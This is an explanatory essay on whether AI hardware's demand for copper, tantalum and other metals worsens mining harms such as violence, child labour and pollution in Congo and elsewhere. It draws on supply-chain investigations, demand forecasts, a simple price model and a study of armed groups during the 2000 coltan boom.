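# Would AI demand for minerals worsen the harms of mining in producer countries?

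## Who is harmed by mining, and how demand reaches them

The computers that train and run artificial intelligence contain copper, tantalum, tin, gold, cobalt and small amounts of many other metals. Some of this metal comes from places where armed groups control the mines, regulators are weak or officials take bribes. If AI companies buy more of it, they may make life worse for the people who live and work there, though it is hard to say how much worse or by what route.

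The sociologist Paola Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, describes AI as a chain of production in which the leading countries create the demand and the social harms fall largely on poorer suppliers. This is a plausible account of who is harmed, but it doesn't settle what *extra* demand does, because her argument is mainly conceptual and she doesn't measure any change in harm. When the price of a metal rises, a digger may earn more, and so may the militia that taxes him. A government may spend its royalties on clinics, or a minister may pocket them. A company rushing to open a new pit may poison a river. Several of these can happen at the same mine in the same year.

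Even the price rise can be hard to attribute to AI. Tantalum prices rose 158 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *AI Demand, African Supply Disruptions Send Tantalum Prices Higher* (2026). Demand for AI servers grew, but at the same time landslides shut a Congolese mine that supplies more than 15 per cent of the world's tantalum.

### What counts as harm

Extraction harm is injury that mining does to nearby people or places. It takes six main forms, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

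| Harm | What counts | What an investigator can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Killing, torture, rape or extortion by people who fight over, guard or tax a mine | Attacks and deaths near mines, before and after a price change |
| Forced or child labour | Work under threat; work by children | Share of a site's workforce |
| Unsafe work | Collapsing pits, toxic dust, mercury | Deaths and injuries per thousand workers |
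| Eviction | Removal of households or miners without consent or fair payment | People moved, and what they received |
| Pollution | Metals, acid or dust in water, soil and air | Concentrations, set against a health limit |
| Lost public revenue | Taxes and royalties that officials or smugglers steal | Gap between what a mine owed or paid and what the treasury received |

Income is not on the list, though it matters a great deal to the people concerned. A village can become both richer and more polluted over five years, so an accurate account has to include both changes.

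### From a hillside to a server

Tantalum is a useful example because investigators have traced much of its supply chain. It comes from an ore called coltan, and about a third of the metal goes into capacitors, small components that steady the flow of electricity on a circuit board.

People dig coltan by hand around Rubaya, a town in the Congolese province of North Kivu. According to Verité's *Trafficking Risk in Sub-Saharan African Supply Chains*, bosses at informal mines in the region oversee teams of diggers, porters, rock crushers and washers. Independent traders, or *négociants*, buy the ore and sell it to government-licensed trading houses.

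M23, an armed group backed by Rwanda's army, has held the Rubaya mines since April 2024, and most of the ore no longer follows this legal route. *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), by the campaign group Global Witness, traced it using customs data and interviews with smugglers. Traders favoured by M23 carry the coltan into Rwanda, often mix it with Rwandan ore and sell it to exporters in the capital, Kigali. It then goes through the ports of Dar es Salaam or Mombasa, and usually through trading firms in places such as the United Arab Emirates or Hong Kong, to smelters, which remove impurities with heat and acid and sell the tantalum as powder, wire or ingots. Eight smelters, six of them in China, processed most of Rwanda's coltan exports between 2023 and September 2025. Around five companies dominate the manufacture of tantalum capacitors, and their customers build phones, cars and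 servers.

Checks on where ore came from can take place at the mine, at the point of export or at the smelter. At the mine, a traceability scheme puts a numbered tag on each bag and records it. One such scheme, ITSCI, covers about 3,000 mine sites in Congo, Rwanda, Burundi and Uganda (ITSCI 2025). This system depends on people attaching the tags honestly. Four traders told Global Witness that smuggled coltan from Rubaya received ITSCI tags. ITSCI replied that its system works and pointed to the exporters it has suspended.

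Export checks can test the ore itself instead of relying on paperwork. Laboratories usually measure the grade of coltan before it leaves Rwanda, and Global Witness saw one sample with a tantalum grade above 41 per cent, much higher than is typical of Rwandan ore. German scientists have developed a chemical "fingerprint" test that compares ore with known deposits. Rwanda has questioned the test's reliability and, according to an expert involved, repeatedly refused to use it.

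Company and industry representatives told the US Geological Survey more than a decade ago that smelters are the last good place to check where ore came from, partly because there are so few of them (Papp, 2014, *Conflict minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo*). Smelters usually mix ore from different origins, according to Global Witness findings reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), and after that no test on the metal can identify the mine it came from. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all report smelters in their supply chains that Global Witness connects to Rubaya coltan. So conflict tantalum may well be in their hardware, but nobody can show that a particular server contains it.

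### Artisanal and industrial mines

Rubaya's miners are artisanal, meaning they work alone or in small teams with hand tools, often without a legal permit. The World Bank's *Achieving Sustainable and Inclusive Artisanal and Small-Scale Mining (ASM)* estimates that about 45 million people worldwide do this work directly. Artisanal miners produce roughly 60 per cent of the world's tantalum and large amounts of tin, tungsten and gold, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation (IISD 2026). An industrial mine operates under a government licence, uses heavy machinery and a processing plant, and needs far fewer workers per tonne.

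Artisanal and industrial mining differ in who gains when mineral prices rise. An artisanal digger's income depends on what his team finds and what the next trader offers, so a price rise can reach him quickly if nobody between him and the exporter keeps it. An employee of an industrial mine earns a wage, and most of a price rise goes to shareholders and, through royalties and profit taxes, to the state.

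They also differ in who can tax them. Whoever controls the road can tax ore that leaves by motorbike. Global Witness reports that M23 charges traders four dollars a kilo at Rubaya and checks their receipts at roadblocks. Elsewhere, state agencies collect the money. The Antwerp research institute IPIS did a field study of what artisanal miners pay in the eastern provinces of Ituri and South Kivu, and found that the existing rules and practices cause smuggling. A militia would struggle to run a large copper mine, which needs electricity, chemicals, spare parts and a buyer willing to sign a contract. People in the finance ministry or involved in negotiating the licence are best placed to take a share of that mine's income.

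Artisanal and industrial mining typically cause different harms. Around 90 per cent of artisanal activity is informal, according to the World Bank's *Better Working Conditions Can Improve Safety and Productivity*, and workers face landslides, mercury and the crushing of rock by hand with little protection. Landslides at Rubaya killed more than 220 people in early 2026, according to a report listed in Mongabay's *DRC’s Critical Minerals Moment* (2026). Amnesty International's *What are ‘critical minerals’ and why do they matter for human rights?* describes child labour and dangerous conditions among artisanal copper and cobalt miners in Congo, and forced evictions around industrial sites there. Pollution is another harm of industrial mining. The corporate-accountability group RAID (2026) and its partners presented four scientific studies of mines run by subsidiaries of CMOC, Glencore and Zijin,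 and called on the companies to cut pollution at source.

Artisanal miners and companies often want the same ground, and Global Voices' *Tensions high in DRC, the global cobalt capital* (2026) describes the friction between them in the mining city of Kolwezi. Artisanal miners, like villagers, can be displaced. IPIS reports that in October 2026 the Congolese authorities decided that tens of thousands of artisanal miners had to leave the Kamilombe copper and cobalt mine near Kolwezi.

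### Eastern and southern Congo

Rubaya and Kolwezi are more than 1,000 kilometres apart, and news reports about "Congo's mines" often run them together.

Eastern Congo, along the borders with Uganda, Rwanda and Burundi, produces coltan (tantalum ore), tin, tungsten and gold, largely from artisanal mines. US and EU conflict-mineral rules cover tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, known as 3TG, or 3T without the gold. Electronics companies focus mostly on coltan, but gold employs far more people. In a USAID-funded survey, IPIS researchers visited 829 active sites between 2021 and 2023 and estimated that 132,320 miners worked there, 85 per cent of them in gold. The region has been at war for nearly three decades, with many armed groups active at once. One of them, M23, took the two provincial capitals, Goma and Bukavu, in early 2025 with the support of several thousand Rwandan troops.

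The southern Congolese provinces of Lualaba and Haut-Katanga lie on the Copperbelt, which continues into Zambia. Copper and cobalt occur there in the same ore. Large companies extract most of it, but the German geological survey BGR (2019) also counted a fluctuating workforce of more than 100,000 artisanal miners. *Artisanal and Small-scale Mining (ASM) of Copper and Cobalt in 2025* (Ciabu, Ombeni and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar number and adds that many international buyers avoid artisanal ore because of regulation and concern for their reputation. Complaints about mining in the south usually concern evictions, pollution, child labour and missing public money, rather than rebel armies. The 3TG rules don't cover copper or cobalt, so a company can comply fully with conflict-mineral law without knowing where its cobalt came from.

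### How demand can raise or lower harm

Extra demand reaches a mine as a higher price, orders for more tonnes, or both. The mix depends on the price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in output when the price changes by one per cent. If the elasticity is 0.2 and the price rises by 50 per cent, output grows by about 10 per cent and the value of sales grows by 65 per cent (1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65), mostly because of the higher price.

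Higher mineral prices can give armed groups more to fight over. Global Witness made this argument about AI in a September 2026 press release carried by allAfrica (2026), saying that armed groups gain more by seizing, taxing and smuggling coltan if data centres compete with arms makers and carmakers for scarce tantalum. If this is right, violence or armed control should increase near mines of a metal after its price rises, and increase less near other mines and in places with no mine. The armed group's income should rise too, which a higher price doesn't guarantee. A percentage tax, such as Rwanda's 5 per cent tax on exports, brings in more as soon as the price goes up, but M23's flat tax of four dollars a kilo brings in nothing extra until the group raises the rate or moves more ore. Counting only battles could also miss some of the harm, because a group that firmly controls a mine may have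 nobody left to fight but still beat and fine the miners.

Minerals may explain less of the fighting than campaigners suppose. The Danish Institute for International Studies and IPIS looked at ten years of data on eastern Congo and found that most conflict had nothing to do with mining, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, *NGO report finds that most conflict in eastern Dem. Rep. of Congo*. Armed groups also raised money in other ways, such as roadblocks. M23 partly fits this pattern. Global Witness itself writes that the group at first showed little interest in minerals, and that coltan became a major source of its funds only after it took Rubaya. Minerals can fund a war that began for other reasons, so it is more promising to test whether mineral money makes wars longer or larger, and not only whether it starts them.

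A higher price can also *reduce* violence, because young men have less reason to join a militia if digging pays better. Evidence for this would be a rise in diggers' own earnings, not just the export price, followed by less recruitment or fewer attacks where mining employs many people. The effect should be weak around industrial mines, which offer few jobs, and wherever an armed group takes the gain. Better pay can also draw children into the pits, so less violence may come with more child labor.

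Amnesty International argues that governments increasingly deregulate and fast-track mining projects in the name of national security, at the expense of human rights and environmental protection. Such expansion can increase total harm by raising the number of tonnes mined, the harm per tonne, or both. A mine that expands by 10 per cent with no change in its practices does about 10 per cent more damage. If haste also raises the harm per tonne by 20 per cent, the total rises by 32 per cent. To show that expansion has become careless, an investigator needs to compare accidents, evictions or pollution per tonne before and after it. Harm per tonne could conceivably fall, for instance where a well-run new mine takes business from deadlier ones.

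Finally, a mining boom can bring in public revenue. Evidence of a public benefit would show that the treasury receives more money and spends it on things like roads and schools, rather than losing track of it. Written rules are a poor guide to whether this will happen. *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2025 meeting whose participants thought the mining sector had plenty of standards but few means of enforcing them, whether on companies or on the governments that distribute the revenue. Sometimes the revenue goes to another country. When smugglers take coltan from Rubaya to Kigali, Rwanda collects the export tax and Congo loses the revenue.

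Economists and political scientists make a broader claim, called the resource curse, that countries rich in minerals or oil tend to grow more slowly, be governed worse or fight more than they otherwise would. They argue that mineral exports push up the currency, which makes the country's farms and factories less competitive abroad. A government funded by royalties has less need to tax its citizens, and so less need to answer to them. Its budget also swings with mineral prices. Holding power becomes more lucrative, which gives rivals a reason to take it by force. This claim is about whole countries over decades, whereas most of the effects described above concern particular places over months or years, so a country could escape the curse and still have a town where the water is unsafe to drink.

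## How much metal AI hardware needs

AI demand can noticeably raise the price of a metal if it takes a large share of world output, or if producers struggle to supply even a little more. AI hardware needs far more of some metals than others. A large data centre holds thousands of tonnes of copper, while the tantalum in a standard server weighs about as much as a pinch of salt.

### What each metal does

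A standard server weighs about 16 kilograms, most of it iron and steel. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) collects estimates for several other metals, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (FP Analytics, 2025) adds gallium and germanium.

| Metal | Where it sits | What it does | Grams in a standard server |
|---|---|---|---|
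| Aluminium | Chassis, heat sinks | Holds the parts and sheds heat | 1,420 |
| Copper | Wiring, circuit boards, heat sinks | Carries current and heat | 1,000 |
| Tin | Solder | Joins components to the board | 60 |
| Tungsten | Chips | Connects the layers of a chip | 10 |
| Gold | Connectors, circuit boards | Makes contacts that don't corrode | 1.2 |
| Rare earths | Hard disks | Form strong magnets | 0.7–5 |
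| Tantalum | Capacitors | Steadies the flow of electricity | 0.3 |
| Gallium | Power converters, some chips | Switches current with little loss | No estimate |
| Germanium | Fibre-optic cables | Helps carry light signals | Mostly outside the server |
| Lithium, sometimes cobalt | Backup batteries | Stores electricity | Outside the server |

These weights are for ordinary servers. Manufacturers keep the exact contents of AI servers secret, but Schön and colleagues conclude that AI servers need more copper, aluminium and rare earths. AI chips draw larger currents, which require thicker conductors. They also give off so much heat that operators are replacing fans with liquid cooling, in which coolant flows through copper or aluminium plates.

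It is less clear whether each new generation of chips takes more metal than the last. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated the metal used to make Nvidia workstation cards, giving rarer metals more weight, and found it roughly flat from 2013 to 2025. But this trend mostly reflects their model's assumption that every card has the same casing, heat sink and circuit board, which together make up more than 99 per cent of the estimated total.

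Batteries keep a data centre running when the grid fails, and they smooth out the sudden swings in power demand that AI training causes. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030.

### Copper inside the data centre and outside it

The most detailed copper estimate comes from *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026), a study by the financial-data company S&P Global. Mining companies such as BHP and Rio Tinto supported the study, as did commodity traders and Google. The mining companies stand to gain if investors and governments expect a shortage, so the study's higher numbers deserve some caution.

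S&P Global estimates that data centres, excluding cryptocurrency sites, contain 30 to 40 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity. Servers hold only 2 to 7 tonnes of that. The rest is in power cables, transformers, switchgear, cooling and backup equipment. The total depends heavily on how much spare equipment the operator installs. Chinese AI training centres often have two of everything and use 47 tonnes per megawatt, compared with 39 for those elsewhere. Cryptocurrency sites, which can tolerate power cuts, use 21.

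Other analysts give different figures for copper. Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* gives 27 tonnes per megawatt for a Microsoft data centre built in Chicago in 2009, and 25 to 30 for AI-focused centres. The equipment maker Schneider Electric estimates up to 66, but that figure includes refits over the building's life.

Data centres also need power lines and power stations, and estimates of the metal these require vary much more. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects about 700,000 tonnes of copper to go into data centres themselves by 2030, and says as much as 5 million more could go into the grid that supplies them. Another consultancy, CRU, attributes only about 1.1 million tonnes of grid copper to data centres. A new line usually serves homes and factories too, so analysts have to decide how much of its copper to attribute to AI.

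S&P Global attributes grid copper to data centres in proportion to their share of electricity use. This could overstate how much copper they require, since most large centres connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines, which contain more aluminium than copper. S&P Global projects that by 2040 data centres will require 1 million tonnes of copper a year beyond what is used inside them, half for power lines and half for renewable power.

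### AI's share of world demand

Nearly all published figures cover all data centres, including those that stream films or run payrolls. S&P Global expects AI training to account for 58 per cent of data-centre copper by 2030, so AI's own use is lower than the figures below.

The IEA's 2025 estimate, reproduced in The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, is less than half of S&P Global's. So is a 2025 forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF, reported in Mining.com's *AI data centers to worsen copper shortage*. Tom's Hardware quotes a much higher forecast from the asset manager Sprott. *Copper industry needs to invest $2.1 trillion over the next 25 years* reports that the mining company BHP expects the digital sector's share of copper demand to grow sixfold.

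| Forecaster | What it counts | Copper per year | Share of world demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, with mining-industry support | Data centres and their power supply | 1.1 million tonnes in 2025, 2.5 million in 2040 | 4%, then 6% |
| IEA, via The Oregon Group | Growth in data-centre capacity | 512,000 tonnes in 2030 | 2% of 2024 demand |
| BloombergNEF, research firm | Data centres | 400,000 tonnes on average to 2035, 572,000 at the 2028 peak | 1.4%, 2% at the peak (of 28 million tonnes) |
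| Sprott, asset manager | Data centres | 1.1 million tonnes in 2030 | About 3% |
| BHP, mining company | Data centres, AI and 5G | Not given | 1%, rising to 6% |

A reasonable estimate for the next few years is about 2 per cent for the data centres alone and perhaps 4 per cent with their power supply. The 6 per cent figure for 2040 is much less certain. S&P Global assumes that electricity shortages never limit construction, and its forecast is still 1.8 million tonnes in both 2030 and 2035. The forecast reaches 2.5 million tonnes in 2040 only because S&P Global adds a second building boom from 2037, for robots and self-driving cars, modelled on the one that followed ChatGPT. Its low case for 2040 is 1.7 million tonnes.

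Electric vehicles use more copper than data centres do. S&P Global estimates that they used 2.6 million tonnes in 2025 and will use 6.3 million in 2040, counting all the copper in the car. The IEA's *Will more electric vehicles mean more mining?* (2026) counts only batteries and motors, which took roughly 2 per cent of mined copper ore in 2024. Armed forces use less, about 300,000 tonnes now and nearly a million by 2040 on S&P Global's figures. Ian Lange, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines, told Inside Climate News that militaries are minor customers for critical minerals, and that power grids, electric vehicles, data centres and general economic growth matter more (*AI, Defense Spending Fuel the Rush to Mine Minerals, Report Says*).

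Forecasters disagree on how fast total copper demand will grow. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* forecasts a rise of about 7 million tonnes by 2040, largely because of electricity networks, while S&P Global forecasts 14 million. Data centres account for 1.4 million tonnes of S&P Global's increase, or a tenth. The same amount would be a fifth of the IEA's increase, though this comparison is rough because it mixes two models.

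AI has a larger effect on demand for gallium. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres' demand in 2030 could equal up to 10 per cent of today's gallium supply. FP Analytics puts the equivalent figure for rare earths at about 3 per cent. China refines 95 per cent of the world's gallium.

There is little evidence on how much tantalum, tin and cobalt AI hardware needs. *Energy-defence-AI convergence spurs demand for critical minerals* (Lehnen and Cotula, 2026) says that reliable projections of AI and defence demand for each mineral are scarce, but simple arithmetic gives a sense of scale. A million standard servers contain 60 tonnes of tin and 300 kilograms of tantalum. If the world uses about 2,000 tonnes of tantalum a year, it would take 67 million such servers to use 1 per cent of that. AI servers probably contain much more, but even two million of them with a hundred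 times as much tantalum each would use only 3 per cent. Power supplies and network equipment would add to this.

AI is very unlikely to be a major *direct* buyer of cobalt, judging by the backup batteries in data centres. The IEA foresees 25 gigawatts of this storage by 2030. If it could run for an hour, all the batteries together would hold 25 gigawatt-hours, less than 2 per cent of the more than 1,500 gigawatt-hours of batteries the world bought in 2025. Four-hour batteries would bring that to 7 per cent. Many of the batteries would contain no cobalt, because cobalt-free lithium iron phosphate batteries are spreading quickly.

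### From gigawatts to a share

AI hardware's share of the world's annual copper use is the capacity in megawatts that companies add in a year, multiplied by the tonnes of copper per megawatt and divided by the tonnes of copper the world uses that year.

S&P Global's figures show about 20 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in 2025. At 35 tonnes per megawatt, that takes 20,000 × 35 = 700,000 tonnes, or 2.5 per cent of the 28 million tonnes the world used. At 25 tonnes per megawatt, the share is 1.8 per cent. The research firm Gartner expects data centres' power demand to grow from 104 to 132 gigawatts in 2026, according to *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Adding 28 gigawatts at 35 tonnes per megawatt would take 3.5 per cent of the same 28 million tonnes.

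Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the power needed for AI alone. It multiplied each AI chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment, and found that running every chip sold through 2025 at once would take about 30 gigawatts. If all that capacity was newly built with 35 tonnes of copper per megawatt, it holds about a million tonnes, roughly what the world uses in two weeks.

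The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Copper use should grow more slowly, because it depends on electrical power and newer chips do more computation per watt. The number of chips also grows more slowly than their computing power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips known as TPUs grew by about 65 per cent, while their total computing power doubled.

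If sales of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, they would rise almost a hundredfold in five years. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to only triple between 2025 and 2030. More efficient chips explain part of this gap, but the IEA also thinks shortages of chips, grid connections and equipment will slow construction. If companies overcome those shortages sooner than it expects, the copper forecasts are too low.

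### From a share to a price

Suppose AI adds *s* per cent to world demand for a metal. The price rises by some percentage *p*, which leads producers to supply more and other buyers to use less. Write *E* for the supply elasticity and *D* for the demand elasticity, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one per cent. Supply grows by *E* × *p* per cent, and purchases grow by *s* − *D* × *p* per cent. The two must match, so:

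*p* = *s* ÷ (*E* + *D*)

With a 2 per cent shift and elasticities of 0.2 each, the price rises by 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 per cent.

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Price rise from a 2% shift | Output rise from a 2% shift | Price rise from a 4% shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.25% | 1.25% | 2.5% |

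These elasticities are illustrative rather than measured. The low values suit the first year or two, when mines run near capacity and engineers have already chosen their materials. The higher values are more plausible over a decade or more.

In the example where the price rises 5 per cent, AI takes 2 per cent of copper output, but output grows by only 1 per cent. Other buyers free up the other half of AI's copper by using less. The higher price applies to all the copper sold. With copper at $13,000 a tonne, suppliers would earn about $18 billion a year more on the 28 million tonnes they already sell, and less than $4 billion on the additional tonnes. So in the short run, AI probably increases the money that companies, officials and armed groups can compete for more than it increases mining.

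The formula also shows why it is so hard to tell from the price alone how much of tantalum's 158 per cent price jump AI caused. In the formula, losing 15 per cent of supply, roughly what the landslides in Congo cut off, raises the price as much as adding 15 per cent to demand. With elasticities of 0.2 each, the landslides would raise the price by about 38 per cent, leaving most of the jump to be explained by AI, stockpiling and other causes. With elasticities of 0.05 each, they would raise it by 150 per cent, nearly the whole jump. These figures are rough because the formula is accurate only for small changes.

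### Substitution, thrift and recycling

How much demand falls when prices rise depends on how easily buyers can do without the metal. Data-centre developers are unusually insensitive to metal prices, according to Tom's Hardware, because they can't easily delay or shrink a project when copper gets more expensive. Most of the reduction in metal use would therefore come from other users, such as carmakers, builders and makers of air conditioners.

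Aluminium is the main alternative to copper. It conducts electricity only about 60 per cent as well, so a cable has to be thicker to carry the same current. This matters little on an overhead power line, where aluminium's lightness is an advantage. In a crowded server hall, thick cables take up scarce space and can block airflow. S&P Global thinks industry has already made most of the feasible switches, a conclusion that favours the study's mining sponsors. Egest Balla, an analyst at CRU, told Tom's Hardware that smaller data-centre operators are starting to look at aluminium for some parts of their sites.

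Engineers can also use less copper for the same job, which the industry calls thrifting. Replacing the copper data cables between racks with optical fibre could save 4 to 5 tonnes of copper per megawatt, a tenth to a sixth of the total. Data centres are moving to high-voltage direct current. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, so the conductors can be thinner. S&P Global's scenarios for 2040 vary the pace of construction but hold copper per megawatt constant, so they may not include some of these savings.

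The minor metals are harder to replace. Export Finance Australia's *World—Rapid critical minerals demand meets incremental supply* includes tantalum, gallium, germanium and indium in this group because advanced electronics depend on their particular properties. This suggests that buyers would cut back little as prices rise, so any given shift in demand would raise prices more.

Scrap provides almost a fifth of the world's refined copper, and people collect more of it when the price rises. Some of the extra output in the table above would therefore come from old cars and buildings, with no extra mining. S&P Global expects scrap from discarded products to grow from 4 million tonnes in 2025 to 10 million in 2040, when it would meet about a quarter of demand.

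Data centres won't yield much copper for recycling soon. A building lasts around 20 years, so most of the cable installed today will stay in place until the 2040s. Servers wear out or become obsolete much sooner, but they hold only a small part of the copper. Recyclers also have less incentive to recover a third of a gram of tantalum than a kilogram of copper.

### By-products

A by-product is a metal that companies recover while producing another, and its output depends more on the main metal's price than on its own. Gallium, for example, comes mainly from aluminium and zinc production. If gallium's price doubles, a refinery may extract more from the ore it already processes, but it won't double its aluminium output just to get more gallium. The IEA notes that this makes the supply of by-products less responsive to price.

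The effect on prices can be large. If data centres added 10 per cent to gallium demand and the elasticities of supply and demand were both 0.1, the price would rise by about 50 per cent. But a rise like that need not cause much extra mining, because the aluminium industry determines how much ore is mined, so the harm from gallium demand may be small.

Congolese mines usually produce more cobalt when they expand copper output, because the two metals share an ore there. Suppose a mine yields one tonne of cobalt for every ten of copper. If higher copper prices lead its owner to produce another 50,000 tonnes of copper, the mine also produces another 5,000 tonnes of cobalt, even if data centres buy no cobalt.

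That extra cobalt would tend to lower the cobalt price. AI demand could therefore reduce the earnings of artisanal miners who dig mainly for cobalt, while raising the earnings of those who dig for copper. The effect on the cobalt price is limited because companies can store the cobalt or leave it in the waste, and because Congo now restricts cobalt exports. Copper mining also yields cobalt only where the two metals occur together, so a new copper mine in Chile wouldn't necessarily produce any.

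### Where the demand lands

A company building a data centre in Virginia buys cable from a manufacturer that buys copper on the world market. This added demand raises the price for every mine that sells at the world price, including those in Arizona and Zambia. The producers that can expand most easily supply the additional copper.

This decade, the metal for AI hardware comes mostly from mines that already exist or are under construction. A new copper mine takes an average of 17 years to go from discovery to production, according to S&P Global. It expects mined supply to rise from 23 million tonnes in 2025 to 27 million in 2030, then fall to 22 million by 2040 unless companies open or expand more mines. AI's effect on villages near future mines would therefore come later, and would depend on whether investors believe today's forecasts.

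Artisanal miners can respond much faster, because a new pit needs little more than shovels and people willing to dig. They produce most of the world's tantalum, so extra demand for that metal is more likely to bring new diggers to places such as Rubaya within months. The diggers might not profit from higher tantalum prices, because M23 controls the trade there.

Some technology firms now want to deal with miners directly. Duncan Wanblad, chief executive of the mining company Anglo American, said in October 2026 that the two industries were in talks, some of them about direct investment in miners (Mckay 2026, *Tech Giants Turn to Miners to Secure Critical Metals*). No technology company had yet bought a stake. Wanblad thought technology companies were unfamiliar with mining's heavy capital costs and its booms and busts.

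A few supply deals exist. Rio Tinto has agreed to supply Amazon's cloud business with copper from the Johnson Camp mine in Arizona, where it uses bacteria to extract the metal in a process called Nuton. In July 2025 Apple signed a $500 million agreement with the American company MP Materials for rare-earth magnets, partly to depend less on China.

Deals like these let a company say more about where its metal came from, but they may do little for miners elsewhere. If Amazon takes copper from Arizona that another manufacturer would have bought, that manufacturer has to buy it elsewhere, possibly from Congo or Zambia. World demand and the world price stay the same. The deal reduces pressure on other mines only if it pays for copper that nobody would otherwise have produced, for example by financing a new process or reopening an idle mine.

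## The coltan price spike of 2000

In 2000, makers of phones, laptops and games consoles seemed about to need far more tantalum than mines could supply. The price of tantalum ore rose about sixfold within a year, then lost most of that gain in the next. Some of the ore came from eastern Congo, where foreign armies, rebels and militias were fighting a war. That makes the spike the closest past parallel to a surge in demand for AI hardware. It is also unusually well documented, because an economist later sent surveyors to hundreds of villages to reconstruct what the armed groups had done.

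### Boom and crash

No exchange sets a price for tantalum ore, so trade journals publish estimates. *Columbium (Niobium) and Tantalum*, Cunningham's chapter in the US Geological Survey's yearbook for 2000, gives three of them. *Metal Bulletin*'s estimate rose from about $30 per pound of tantalum oxide to between $180 and $240 during 2000, then fell to between $55 and $75 by July 2001.

Real demand explains part of the rise. World consumption grew by 38 per cent in 2000 and exceeded supply by at least a tenth, according to *Fortunes of war* (Jackson 2003), a study of the coltan trade for the Overseas Development Institute. Fear of a shortage probably explains much of the rest. The two big tantalum processors, Cabot and H.C. Starck, worried about running short and placed large orders on expensive long-term contracts, according to Michael Nest's book *Coltan*, as quoted by Gamepressure. The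 trade-press article *Tantalum's conflicted future* calls the belief in a coming shortage "wholly unfounded". In 2001 electronics sales slowed, buyers found they had too much stock, and the largest producer, the Australian company Sons of Gwalia, raised its output.

Jackson visited the Congolese provinces of North and South Kivu three times between September 2000 and April 2002. People there talked of "coltan fever", and boys as young as ten left the fields to dig. The district of Kibabi, which used to send beans to the city of Goma, began buying them from Goma to feed its miners. In most of the markets Jackson tracked, the dollar price of manioc, a staple food, rose by 300 to 400 per cent in two years. War and bad roads caused some of this, but at the height of the boom manioc cost more in Sake, a country market near the mines, than in the city Sake normally supplied. A family with no coltan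 income could easily have ended up worse off.

Most of the money went to people higher up the supply chain. One trader bought coltan near the mines at about $25 a kilo and sold it in the city of Bukavu for about $30, while the world price was around $200. Jackson estimated that exports of 100 tonnes a month sold abroad for $17 million a month more than traders received. The RCD, a Rwandan-backed rebel group that ran much of the Kivus, tried to capture more of the money by giving one company a monopoly on coltan purchases in return for $1 million a month. It dropped the scheme in April 2001, when the company fell behind on its payments.

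The armed groups kept control of the trade after the crash. Independent traders went out of business (the one who had been buying at $25 lost $13,000), while those with friends in the Rwandan army or the RCD kept trading. RCD officials told Jackson that South Kivu alone exported 1,066 tonnes in 2001. Some diggers who had lost their income apparently turned to robbery and posed as militiamen.

### Why a bandit might stay

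The economist Mancur Olson distinguished roving bandits, who loot a place and leave, from stationary bandits, who hold it and tax it. Suppose a mine produces $1,000 of ore a month. A gang that steals a month's output gets $1,000 once, because the diggers flee. A gang that takes 30 per cent every month has $1,200 after four months. It also has a reason to keep other thieves out and to keep the tax low enough that people go on digging.

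Holding a mine is expensive because an armed group has to pay guards, staff a roadblock and fight off rivals. These costs don't rise much with the price of ore, so a higher price makes more mines worth holding and worth attacking.

Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, added that how armed groups tax mining should depend on the metal. Porters carry coltan from the mine in sacks of up to 75 kilos, so a few armed men on the path can weigh it and take a share. Gold is much harder to tax. Over the period he studied, a gram of it was worth about as much as 130 grams of coltan, and a miner who finds a gram or two in a day can hide it in his clothes or swallow it. An armed group that wants a share of the gold has to charge miners for permission to work, or wait until they spend their earnings and then tax the village where their families live.

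A rise in the coltan price should therefore lead armed groups to settle at the mines and tax the ore, while a rise in the gold price should lead them to settle in the villages and tax people and markets.

### The village survey

To test this, Sánchez de la Sierra sent ten surveyors to 239 villages in North and South Kivu that served 411 mines. The average mine was ten hours' walk from its village. Between 2012 and 2015, the surveyors spent a week in each village. They trained elders and people who knew the mines to compile a local history, interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households in private, and held a day-long meeting to compare the accounts. This produced a yearly record from 1995 to 2013 of who attacked, taxed and controlled each place.

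He then estimated this equation:

*Y* = village effect + year effect + *a* × (coltan site) × log(coltan price) + *b* × (gold site) × log(gold price) + error

*Y* is 1 if, say, an armed group taxed ore there that year, and 0 if not. The village effect removes anything permanent about a place, such as its remoteness, and the year effect removes anything that affected the whole region, such as a peace deal. So *a* measures how much more coltan sites changed than other sites when the coltan price moved. He used US prices because armed groups could influence local prices.

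The table gives his results as percentage-point changes in probability for a one-unit rise in the log of the price. If he used natural logarithms, as economists usually do, a one-unit rise means the price is multiplied by 2.7. He describes the effects as those of a doubling, which would then somewhat overstate the effect of a doubling. Asterisks mark results that chance alone would produce less than 5 per cent of the time.

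| What happened that year | Coltan price rises | Gold price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacked the village or its mines | +20* | −6 |
| An armed group taxed ore leaving the mine | +6* | −4 |
| An armed group charged miners to enter | +1 | +4 |
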